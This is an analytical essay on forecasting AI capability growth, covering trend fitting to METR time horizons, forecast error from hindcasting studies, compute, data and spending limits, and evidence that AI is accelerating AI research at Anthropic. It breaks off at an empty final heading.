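
Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released from 2019 to November 2025. They estimated that the inflection point was already in the past, on 6 June 2025. By their measure, the S-curve's error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons and they had fitted the horizons themselves, which gives the largest values the most weight.

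The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its value at the inflection point. Leading models released within about two months of June 2025 had horizons of roughly 90 to 140 minutes, so the ceiling was probably between 3 and 4.6 hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026, and although this curve fitted past data best, its ceiling was already too low for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four days earlier. The bottom of METR's interval for that model's horizon was 5.3 hours.

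Ge and colleagues had presented the curve as evidence that the exponential forecasts were fragile, not as a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their more interesting argument explains why growth might look exponential. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning (the step-by-step working that developers began training models to do around 2024), each of which follows its own S-curve. They prove that when several such curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied, the product keeps growing quickly until the last component levels off. In this account, extending METR's trend assumes that a new breakthrough will arrive each time an old one runs out.

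Their two-part model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and stayed close to METR's exponential until about July. METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, with no sign of a plateau. Gains from reasoning may have lasted longer than the model implied, or another improvement may have sustained the trend. We can't tell which from the time horizons alone.

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss makes a similar point about the data. Four curves fitted METR's version 1.1 results about equally well: a straight line in ability (which means exponential growth in the horizon), two curves that accelerate, and one that levels off. The table gives the average date when each curve reaches a 50% horizon of a given length.

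| Curve | One month of human work | 125 years of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The three curves that keep rising give dates that differ by ten months for the nearer forecast and by more than two and a half years for the further one. The fourth curve plateaus, and the data didn't rule that out either. A better fit to past data can't show which curve is right, so a forecaster needs other evidence.

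### Fifty-three other technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) imagined a sceptic asking, "How do we know that the historical trend will continue?" To answer this, they measured how accurate people's forecasts would have been in the past if they had assumed that it would.

They collected records of the cost of 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. They then used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened. In their main test, they made about 6,400 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five most recent yearly changes in cost.

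Their model of progress is a random walk with drift. If *y*ₜ is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *μ* is the underlying rate of change and *n*ₜ is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. For AI, *y* could be the logarithm of a time horizon, with *K* measured in doublings.

If a technology gets well ahead of a straight line fitted through its past data, a forecaster who trusts the line expects it to fall back towards the line. A forecaster using a random walk starts from the technology's current level and adds the usual rate of change, because in this model past shocks have a lasting effect on the level. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

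### Where the forecast error comes from

Suppose a forecaster has observed *m* steps and wants to predict *τ* steps ahead. The natural estimate of the rate is the average change per observed step, and the forecast is today's level plus *τ* times that average. This forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

The first is that new shocks will arrive. If they are independent, their variances add up, so *τ* shocks contribute *K*²*τ*.

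The other source of error is that the estimated rate is slightly wrong, because it includes the average of *m* past shocks. That average has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecaster repeats the same error at each of the *τ* steps, which multiplies the error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*², giving *K*²*τ*²/*m*.

Past and future shocks are independent, so the variance of the whole error is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

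In short forecasts, nearly all the error comes from new shocks. Misjudging the rate adds as much error as the shocks when the forecast is as long as the record (*τ* = *m*), and more when the forecast is longer.

"One interval ahead" can mean a single model generation or a period as long as the record, and the formula can be used to compare the two. The comparison here uses values assumed for illustration, not estimates for AI: a record of 12 quarters, *K* = 0.5 doublings, and one model generation per quarter.

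| | One quarter ahead | Twelve quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from new shocks | 0.25 | 3 |
| Variance from the misjudged rate | 0.02 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | 0.52 doublings | 2.45 doublings |
| The same as a factor | 1.4 | 5.5 |

If the measured rate is half a doubling per quarter, the forecast for one quarter ahead is 1.4-fold growth, and about two-thirds of outcomes would fall between no growth and a doubling. The forecast for twelve quarters ahead is 64-fold growth, and two-thirds of outcomes would fall between about 12-fold and 350-fold. A legislator would probably want different laws for the two ends of that range.

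However, a longer forecast is safer if it claims only that there will be some progress. On these numbers, the chance that the quantity will be no higher than today is 17% after one quarter but less than 1% after twelve, although the size of the gain becomes less certain as the interval grows.

Paul Saffo's rule is to look back twice as far as one looks forward, so by that rule a record of 12 quarters supports a forecast of six. The forecast's standard deviation would then be 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.8. Error in the estimated rate would account for a third of the variance, compared with half in a 12-quarter forecast.

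### When shocks are correlated

In the hindcasts, errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond matched the real errors by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. With this carryover, bad years tend to follow bad years, so the shocks cancel out less.

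In the same illustration, this leaves the standard deviation for a one-quarter forecast at 0.52 doublings, because errors have had hardly any time to build up. For a twelve-quarter forecast, it rises from 2.45 to 3.28 doublings, or from a factor of 5.5 to a factor of 9.7. Two-thirds of outcomes would then lie between about 7-fold and 620-fold growth. The forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same short record, which makes the expected errors about a tenth larger still.

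For AI, even the one-quarter figure is probably too optimistic, because the forecaster doesn't know today's level exactly. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings. If the errors are roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings, larger than the 0.52 for a quarter's progress. Better tests of current models could therefore improve a short forecast more than a better theory of progress would.

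### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Farmer and Lafond's results are good evidence that trends in technology are worth extrapolating. In 2015 they used all 33 yearly changes in their solar panel data to forecast that prices would probably keep falling by about 10% a year, and had about a 5% chance of being as high in 2030 as in 2013. Their forecasts also improved when based on longer records, up to the 16 years they tested in detail, as one would expect if each technology's rate of change stayed fairly constant.

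But their 53 technologies, like a gallery of AI successes, were selected for having improved. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the original 66, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because the full record showed no clear improvement. Someone forecasting partway through that record wouldn't have known which technologies would end up on the list. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse could have been left out, even though it is the kind of case a forecaster would get wrong. The hindcasts were therefore a slightly easier task than forecasting AI progress.

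AI is also outside the range of their data. The fastest-improving technology in their sample was DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months. Even the slowest of METR's published trends doubles every seven months. The two quantities aren't directly comparable, but the difference matters because faster-improving technologies in the sample were less predictable. Yearly noise was about three-quarters as large as the yearly rate of improvement. If that relationship held for a quantity that doubles every six months, *K* would be nearly 0.8 doublings per quarter, and every standard deviation in the illustration would be about 50% larger.

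A dollar is also a much better unit than any measure of AI ability. Farmer and Lafond thought their forecasts were made worse by units that changed meaning over time, such as the price of a television set while sets were improving. A time horizon has the same problem if a doubling means something different for week-long tasks than for hour-long ones.

Forecasters can also extrapolate from cumulative production instead of time. An experience curve relates a product's cost to the total amount ever produced, and in an earlier comparison that Farmer and Lafond cite, experience curves predicted costs about as well as a simple time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tests them with the same kind of hindcasting, but gives the imaginary forecaster the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Anyone who ties AI progress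 to training compute has the same problem, because even an accurate curve won't help if the forecast of compute is wrong.

### The speed-up since 2024

The error formula assumes a constant underlying rate. Farmer and Lafond knew that rates sometimes change permanently, and such breaks contributed to the errors in their hindcasts. They concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But the record for AI is short, and there is evidence that it contains a large break.

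Epoch AI first reported that in April 2024 progress on its Capabilities Index had sped up by 90%, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

Random shocks can produce an apparent break even when the underlying rate hasn't changed. With the values assumed above, the difference between the measured rates of two neighbouring eight-quarter stretches has a standard deviation of 0.25 doublings per quarter. That is half the rate itself, so an apparent speed-up of 40% in a single series would be unremarkable. A break is even easier to find if the analyst can choose where to put it.

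Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tests how well eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date, predict later data. Its analysts fitted each curve to the early part of a record, measured its error on the later part, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. Their main criterion was the error over the following six months. They also checked whether removing a single data point would change which curve predicted best.

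Epoch AI ran the test on four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems. On the first three, a single straight line did worse than curves that accelerate. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

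The exception was WeirdML V2, where a single straight line fit the data best. This benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training them for. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis might have missed a speed-up.

This is much stronger evidence of a break than a line bent to fit the data. Even so, whoever drew the separate line for reasoning models already knew that those models had arrived. No forecaster could have drawn it in early 2024, so detecting the break afterwards doesn't show that forecasters can predict one.

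"General capability" is also a loose term for what these measures capture. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that people design benchmarks around the models of the day, so the speed-up in both the Capabilities Index and the time horizon may come from a shared flaw in measurement. Epoch AI concedes part of this, since its three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three unrelated tests would be, but it still supports a speed-up in programming and mathematics.

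The choice of scale can also create a bend. A model improving at a constant pace would pass quickly through the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, then appear to slow down on their corrected scale. METR's own chart is less prone to this distortion because it tracks ability more closely.

The exact date of the break is also uncertain. April 2024 is five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, which counts against the theory that reasoning caused the change. But reasoning models may have brought a sudden jump as well as faster growth, and a fitted line that can change slope but not jump would have to steepen early to fit both. Epoch AI has also noted that its earlier method looked for a single breakpoint, whereas real accelerations may be gradual.

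### Choosing where to start the record

Once there is a break, a forecaster has to decide whether to include the data from before it. METR calculated doubling times in January 2026 for three different starting dates, and the choice made an enormous difference:

| Record starts in | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 48-fold |
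| 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold | about 330-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | about 5,000-fold |

The three-year forecast is about a hundred times higher (6.7 more doublings) with the latest starting date than with the earliest. The 3.6-month doubling time (about 110 days) reported in November falls between the two shorter estimates.

A longer record averages out more shocks, while a shorter one is more relevant if the rate has changed. With *K* = 0.5 doublings and independent shocks, using two years of data instead of seven raises the standard deviation of a three-year forecast from 2.1 doublings to 2.7. That increase is small compared with the 6.7 doublings between the central forecasts from the two starting dates. An error bar calculated from one starting date therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty, and a forecaster who publishes only one should explain why the earlier data no longer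 apply.

GPT-4 scored 126 on the Capabilities Index in March 2023. Epoch AI puts the trend for models without reasoning at 6 points a year, which would have taken the best score to about 148 by November 2026. Starting from o1-mini's score of 137 in September 2024 and adding 14 points a year gives about 167 for the same month. The record in November 2026 was 174, held by Claude Fable 5.2. The forecast from the later starting date was much closer, but still too low by about half a year of progress.

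There may have been another break in late 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

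At 1.1 there is hardly a break, and at 2.9 even the trend since 2024 is badly out of date. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the new rate is real, a forecaster who extended the 2024 trend in October 2025 needed a new forecast within a year, long before a law that takes three years could come into force.

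## What drives the gains and whether it can last

A trend is easier to trust if we know its causes and can check whether they will continue. Researchers can measure some of the inputs to AI better than AI ability itself. Most of those inputs depend on spending that can't keep growing at its present rate for many more years. AI's own work on AI research could counteract the effect of slower spending growth.

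### Training compute

Researchers estimate training compute from the number of chips, their speed, the length of the run and the share of the chips' capacity that the developer used. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of fourfold to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 200 times as much as PaLM took a little over three years earlier, roughly what the trend implies.

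Most of this growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of training a frontier model rises 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises about 1.49-fold. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. If developers stopped raising their budgets, better chips alone would double training compute only every 1.7 years.

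### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to the resources used in training. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the best-known one:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. *N* is the number of weights in the network, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited resources, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Training compute is about 6*ND*.

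The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Ten times as many of each would take a hundred times the compute and lower the loss to 1.81. That would roughly halve the part of the loss that training can remove, from 0.25 to 0.12. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years.

The loss averages over all kinds of text, so it is a poor measure of any one skill. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns arithmetic perfectly might cut its loss on those tokens from 3 to almost 0, but its average loss would fall by only 0.00003.

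Skills that need many correct steps can also appear suddenly. If a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it and each step is equally risky, then steady improvement on the steps looks like this:

| Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

If a task with many steps is scored only on completion, the score stays almost at zero until the error rate per step is quite low, then rises rapidly. To predict when that rise will come, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the task has and how the error rate at each step depends on the loss. The scaling law includes neither, so it supports the claim that more compute will keep improving models but can't be used to predict when they will gain a given skill.

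### Better algorithms and falling prices

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the growth in training compute gives growth in "effective compute" of about 17-fold a year. The efficiency figure is less certain than the compute figure because researchers can't count algorithmic improvements directly, as they can chips.

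Prices have fallen even faster. Stewart reports an estimate by David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has dropped about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's sample. Cheaper chips explain part of the drop, and competition between sellers may explain more, so the drop doesn't measure algorithmic progress alone.

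Making an existing AI capability cheaper is also different from creating a new one. Lower prices matter for the frontier mainly because developers can spend the savings on more attempts or longer reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks, probably contributed a lot to the speed-up since 2024. Developers publish too little about what they spend on it for outsiders to estimate its growth reliably. But that growth is likely to slow as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute. Suppose it uses 2% of a developer's training compute and grows 25-fold a year while the total grows fivefold. Its share would reach 10% after one year and 50% after two. After that, its share could at most double, so its growth would soon have to slow to the rate of the total.

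*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted on these grounds that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which still implied tenfold growth a year. The slowdown had not arrived by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's reasoning model o1, showed that accuracy on a mathematics contest rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used for each answer. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying the computation by roughly the same factor. Falling prices can make several such increases affordable, but a user who needs an answer within a minute can't wait ten times as long.

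Generating answers also takes chips that developers could use for training. Stewart cites an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. That leaves plenty of capacity for longer answers, as long as customers will pay for them.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, down from about sixfold in 2023. A leading developer whose compute grows fivefold a year therefore doubles its share of the supply every year. If it starts with 10%, it would need 80% after three years and more than the entire supply after four.

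Epoch AI points out that the top developers still use only part of the world's AI compute, so their share can grow faster than the total for a while. After that, their growth will depend on how fast the whole supply grows. Spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. If chips keep improving at their present rate, this spending would have to rise about 3.4-fold a year for the whole supply to grow fivefold a year. After three years it would be around $38 trillion, more than the annual output of the United States.

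Memory may run short sooner. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (Android Authority, 2026) cites the market researcher IDC as saying that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of available memory capacity. AI's share can double only once more, and then growth has to come from new factories or designs that need less memory.

The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI estimates that one of this size takes about two years to build. The largest it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Computing power at the largest site would therefore grow a little over twofold a year. To keep up the fivefold annual trend, developers would have to train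 models across several sites.

Large data centres take so long to build that most of those operating in 2028 must already be planned or under construction. Forecasters can therefore predict the supply of compute more easily two years ahead than five.

The length of training runs has a limit too. Epoch AI found that runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods and may finish first. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If the other sources of growth continued unchanged, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

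### Data

In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the most efficient use of extra compute is to increase weights and data in roughly equal proportion. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text must therefore grow about 2.2-fold a year. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion in 2024. At 2.2-fold growth a year, training would exhaust the stock in under four years, around 2028.

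Reinforcement learning eases this shortage because the model learns from its own attempts, but only on tasks that developers can score reliably. The shortage may therefore make progress more uneven across tasks before it slows progress overall.

### Who pays

Spending on compute is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

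Revenue has grown fast enough to encourage this. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But the growth is uneven. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter.

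Investors have to cover the difference, and they became more nervous in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%. 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Later in November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risk. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that uses the money to buy its chips. If demand then falls, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment.

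Share prices are poor evidence of whether the technology is improving, but they affect how cheaply companies can raise money, so a lasting fall could slow compute growth. The effect on models would be delayed, since companies are likely to finish data centres that are nearly built.

### How slower compute growth lengthens a doubling time

Whitfill and colleagues examined how a slowdown in compute growth would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress by limiting both training runs and the search for better algorithms.

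Let *g* stand for a growth rate in doublings per year. The model has two equations:

*g*(horizon) = *k* × [*g*(compute) + *g*(algorithms)]

*g*(algorithms) = *c* × *g*(compute)

Here *k* is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute, and *c* is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*g*(horizon) = *k*(1 + *c*) × *g*(compute)

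As long as *k* and *c* stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

For example, suppose a developer's compute growth slows from fivefold a year to 2.5-fold, the current growth in chip supply. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings a year, and 2.5-fold growth is 1.32. A seven-month doubling time for the horizon would therefore become

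7 × 2.32 / 1.32 ≈ 12.3 months.

The last column of this table drops the second equation and lets algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year despite the slowdown.

| Doubling time before the slowdown | Algorithms slow too | Algorithms don't slow |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 12.3 months | 9.2 months |
| 3.6 months | 6.3 months | 4.8 months |

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow about 1,000-fold in three years. If compute growth slows by nearly half, they grow about 190-fold, or about 50-fold if algorithmic progress slows too. Even 50-fold growth is rapid, so a forecaster can expect this slowdown and still expect very different AI systems in three years.

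Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projection that compute growth will slow from about 2028. The model then projects a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute (*R*² = 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently the developers used the compute). They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and the line seemed to flatten near the top.

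The speed-up since 2024 is a bigger problem for the model, which assumes that compute and horizons grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Later data show horizons growing faster while training compute stayed on its old trend, so something other than compute must have contributed. Candidates include reinforcement learning and AI's own work on algorithms. The model leaves out the latter by assuming that experiments are limited only by compute, not by labour.

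### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could speed up even if compute grew no faster. This is called recursive self-improvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is the most direct evidence that something like it has begun.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched the progress from October 2023 to October 2025. METR's staff put the speed-up at about twofold but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team also interviewed about 15 employees. The team confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted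 for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the hardest part of the assessment for outsiders to check because, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it meant the redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers. That is plausible, but readers still have to trust METR for much of the argument.

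There are some reasons to trust METR's findings. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to their models. Its staff had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz, so they were probably not trying to confirm one.

The measurement could overstate or understate the acceleration. METR warned that the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. But Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with the Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased models makes the acceleration clearer. Anyone relying on public benchmarks would therefore learn about such a change late.

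### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the overall pace of progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Researchers improve algorithms, but part of the progress comes from training compute, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. If algorithms have to supply the whole speed-up, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

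Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. To triple that speed, labour has to be nine times as productive. Because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, the productivity boost has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that the boost today is tenfold, allowing for uncertainty about both the speed-up and AI's share of it.

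Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold from AI, but people are bad at judging this. In METR's trial, developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a fourfold boost very unlikely, where fourfold means that AI is as useful as having employees do everything, including meetings, at four times the speed.

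Estimates based on the amount of code are lower. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled productivity, provided the code is as good as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

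A twofold or threefold boost would not be enough to double the overall pace of progress under Cotra's assumptions. Either researchers have become far more productive than the code indicates, progress has sped up by less than METR estimated, or labour matters more relative to compute than Cotra assumed. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

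The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

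They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods give similar dates. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, depending on how uncertainty is treated. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their productivity gives mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on data about one company and a short period of rapid change.

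Lifland and colleagues also examined only the runs of their old model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. The median date in those runs was February 2027. This selection makes sense if the model was basically right and an unlikely outcome happened. But if the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, the few runs that matched may be a poor guide to what comes next. The researchers looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

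There is a third possibility, which is that METR's estimate is too high. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% probability that the speed-up is real, and that METR would report a doubling 60% of the time if it were. If METR would also report one by mistake 10% of the time, the probability after reading the assessment is

(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%.

If METR would make that mistake only 1% of the time, the probability is 71%. These numbers are invented, and someone who never trusted the old model should start with a probability above 4%. But they show how much depends on METR's reliability when the most informative evidence is secret.

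### Google's two accounts

By contrast, Google's October safety report found no significant speed-up in AI research at Google DeepMind. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, adds that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

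On 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. This may reflect a real change since the October report, or he may be using the term more loosely, to include any help AI gives researchers. Faster releases don't show which is true, since a lab can release models more often while improving each one by less. The October finding deserves more weight because it came with measurements, but it may already be out of date.

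### Automating tasks and automating research

Sceptics argue that AI can take over many of a researcher's tasks without speeding up research very much. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The whole job then goes

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. If AI does half the work instantly, the job goes only twice as fast. A tenfold boost, like the one Cotra estimates, requires AI to speed up at least 90% of the work.

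Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August. Even if Claude did that work instantly, the boost from it alone would be at most 1.35-fold. AI's total contribution could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, and researchers can switch to projects that suit AI. Still, the estimate suggests that most of a tenfold boost would have to come from work in which people are still involved.

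Code output also grew far more than progress did. Citing a securities filing, Infobae (2026) reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* that code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. METR estimated that progress doubled. Evidently, either writing code was not the main constraint on research, or much of the extra code had little value.

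Tests of complete research jobs suggest the same. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether frontier models can automate AI research, and Stewart summarises the result as "not yet". Chan and Huamani report that METR also believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

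Slow experiments and the need for human judgement are good reasons to doubt that faster coding means faster research. They count less against METR's main estimate, which measured how quickly the models improved and so already includes any such delays. A sceptic of that estimate has to argue instead that the benchmarks miss the harder kinds of ability, or that the speed-up won't compound.

Naam argues against compounding in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, and estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement *r* times as large, the loop sustains itself only when *r* is at least 1. Naam's estimate puts *r* at about 0.1 to 0.2. The total gain is then 1/(1 − *r*) times the original gain, which makes it only 11–25% larger.

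METR's assessment came out six weeks later and is a reason to raise the estimate of *r*, though it doesn't show that *r* has reached 1. A speed-up can come from a large one-off boost to productivity and then level off as good ideas become harder to find. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that this forecast could fail too. Even if Naam is right that no runaway will follow, a law that takes three years would, if the current pace holds, arrive after six years' worth of progress at the old rate.

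## How earlier forecasts turned out

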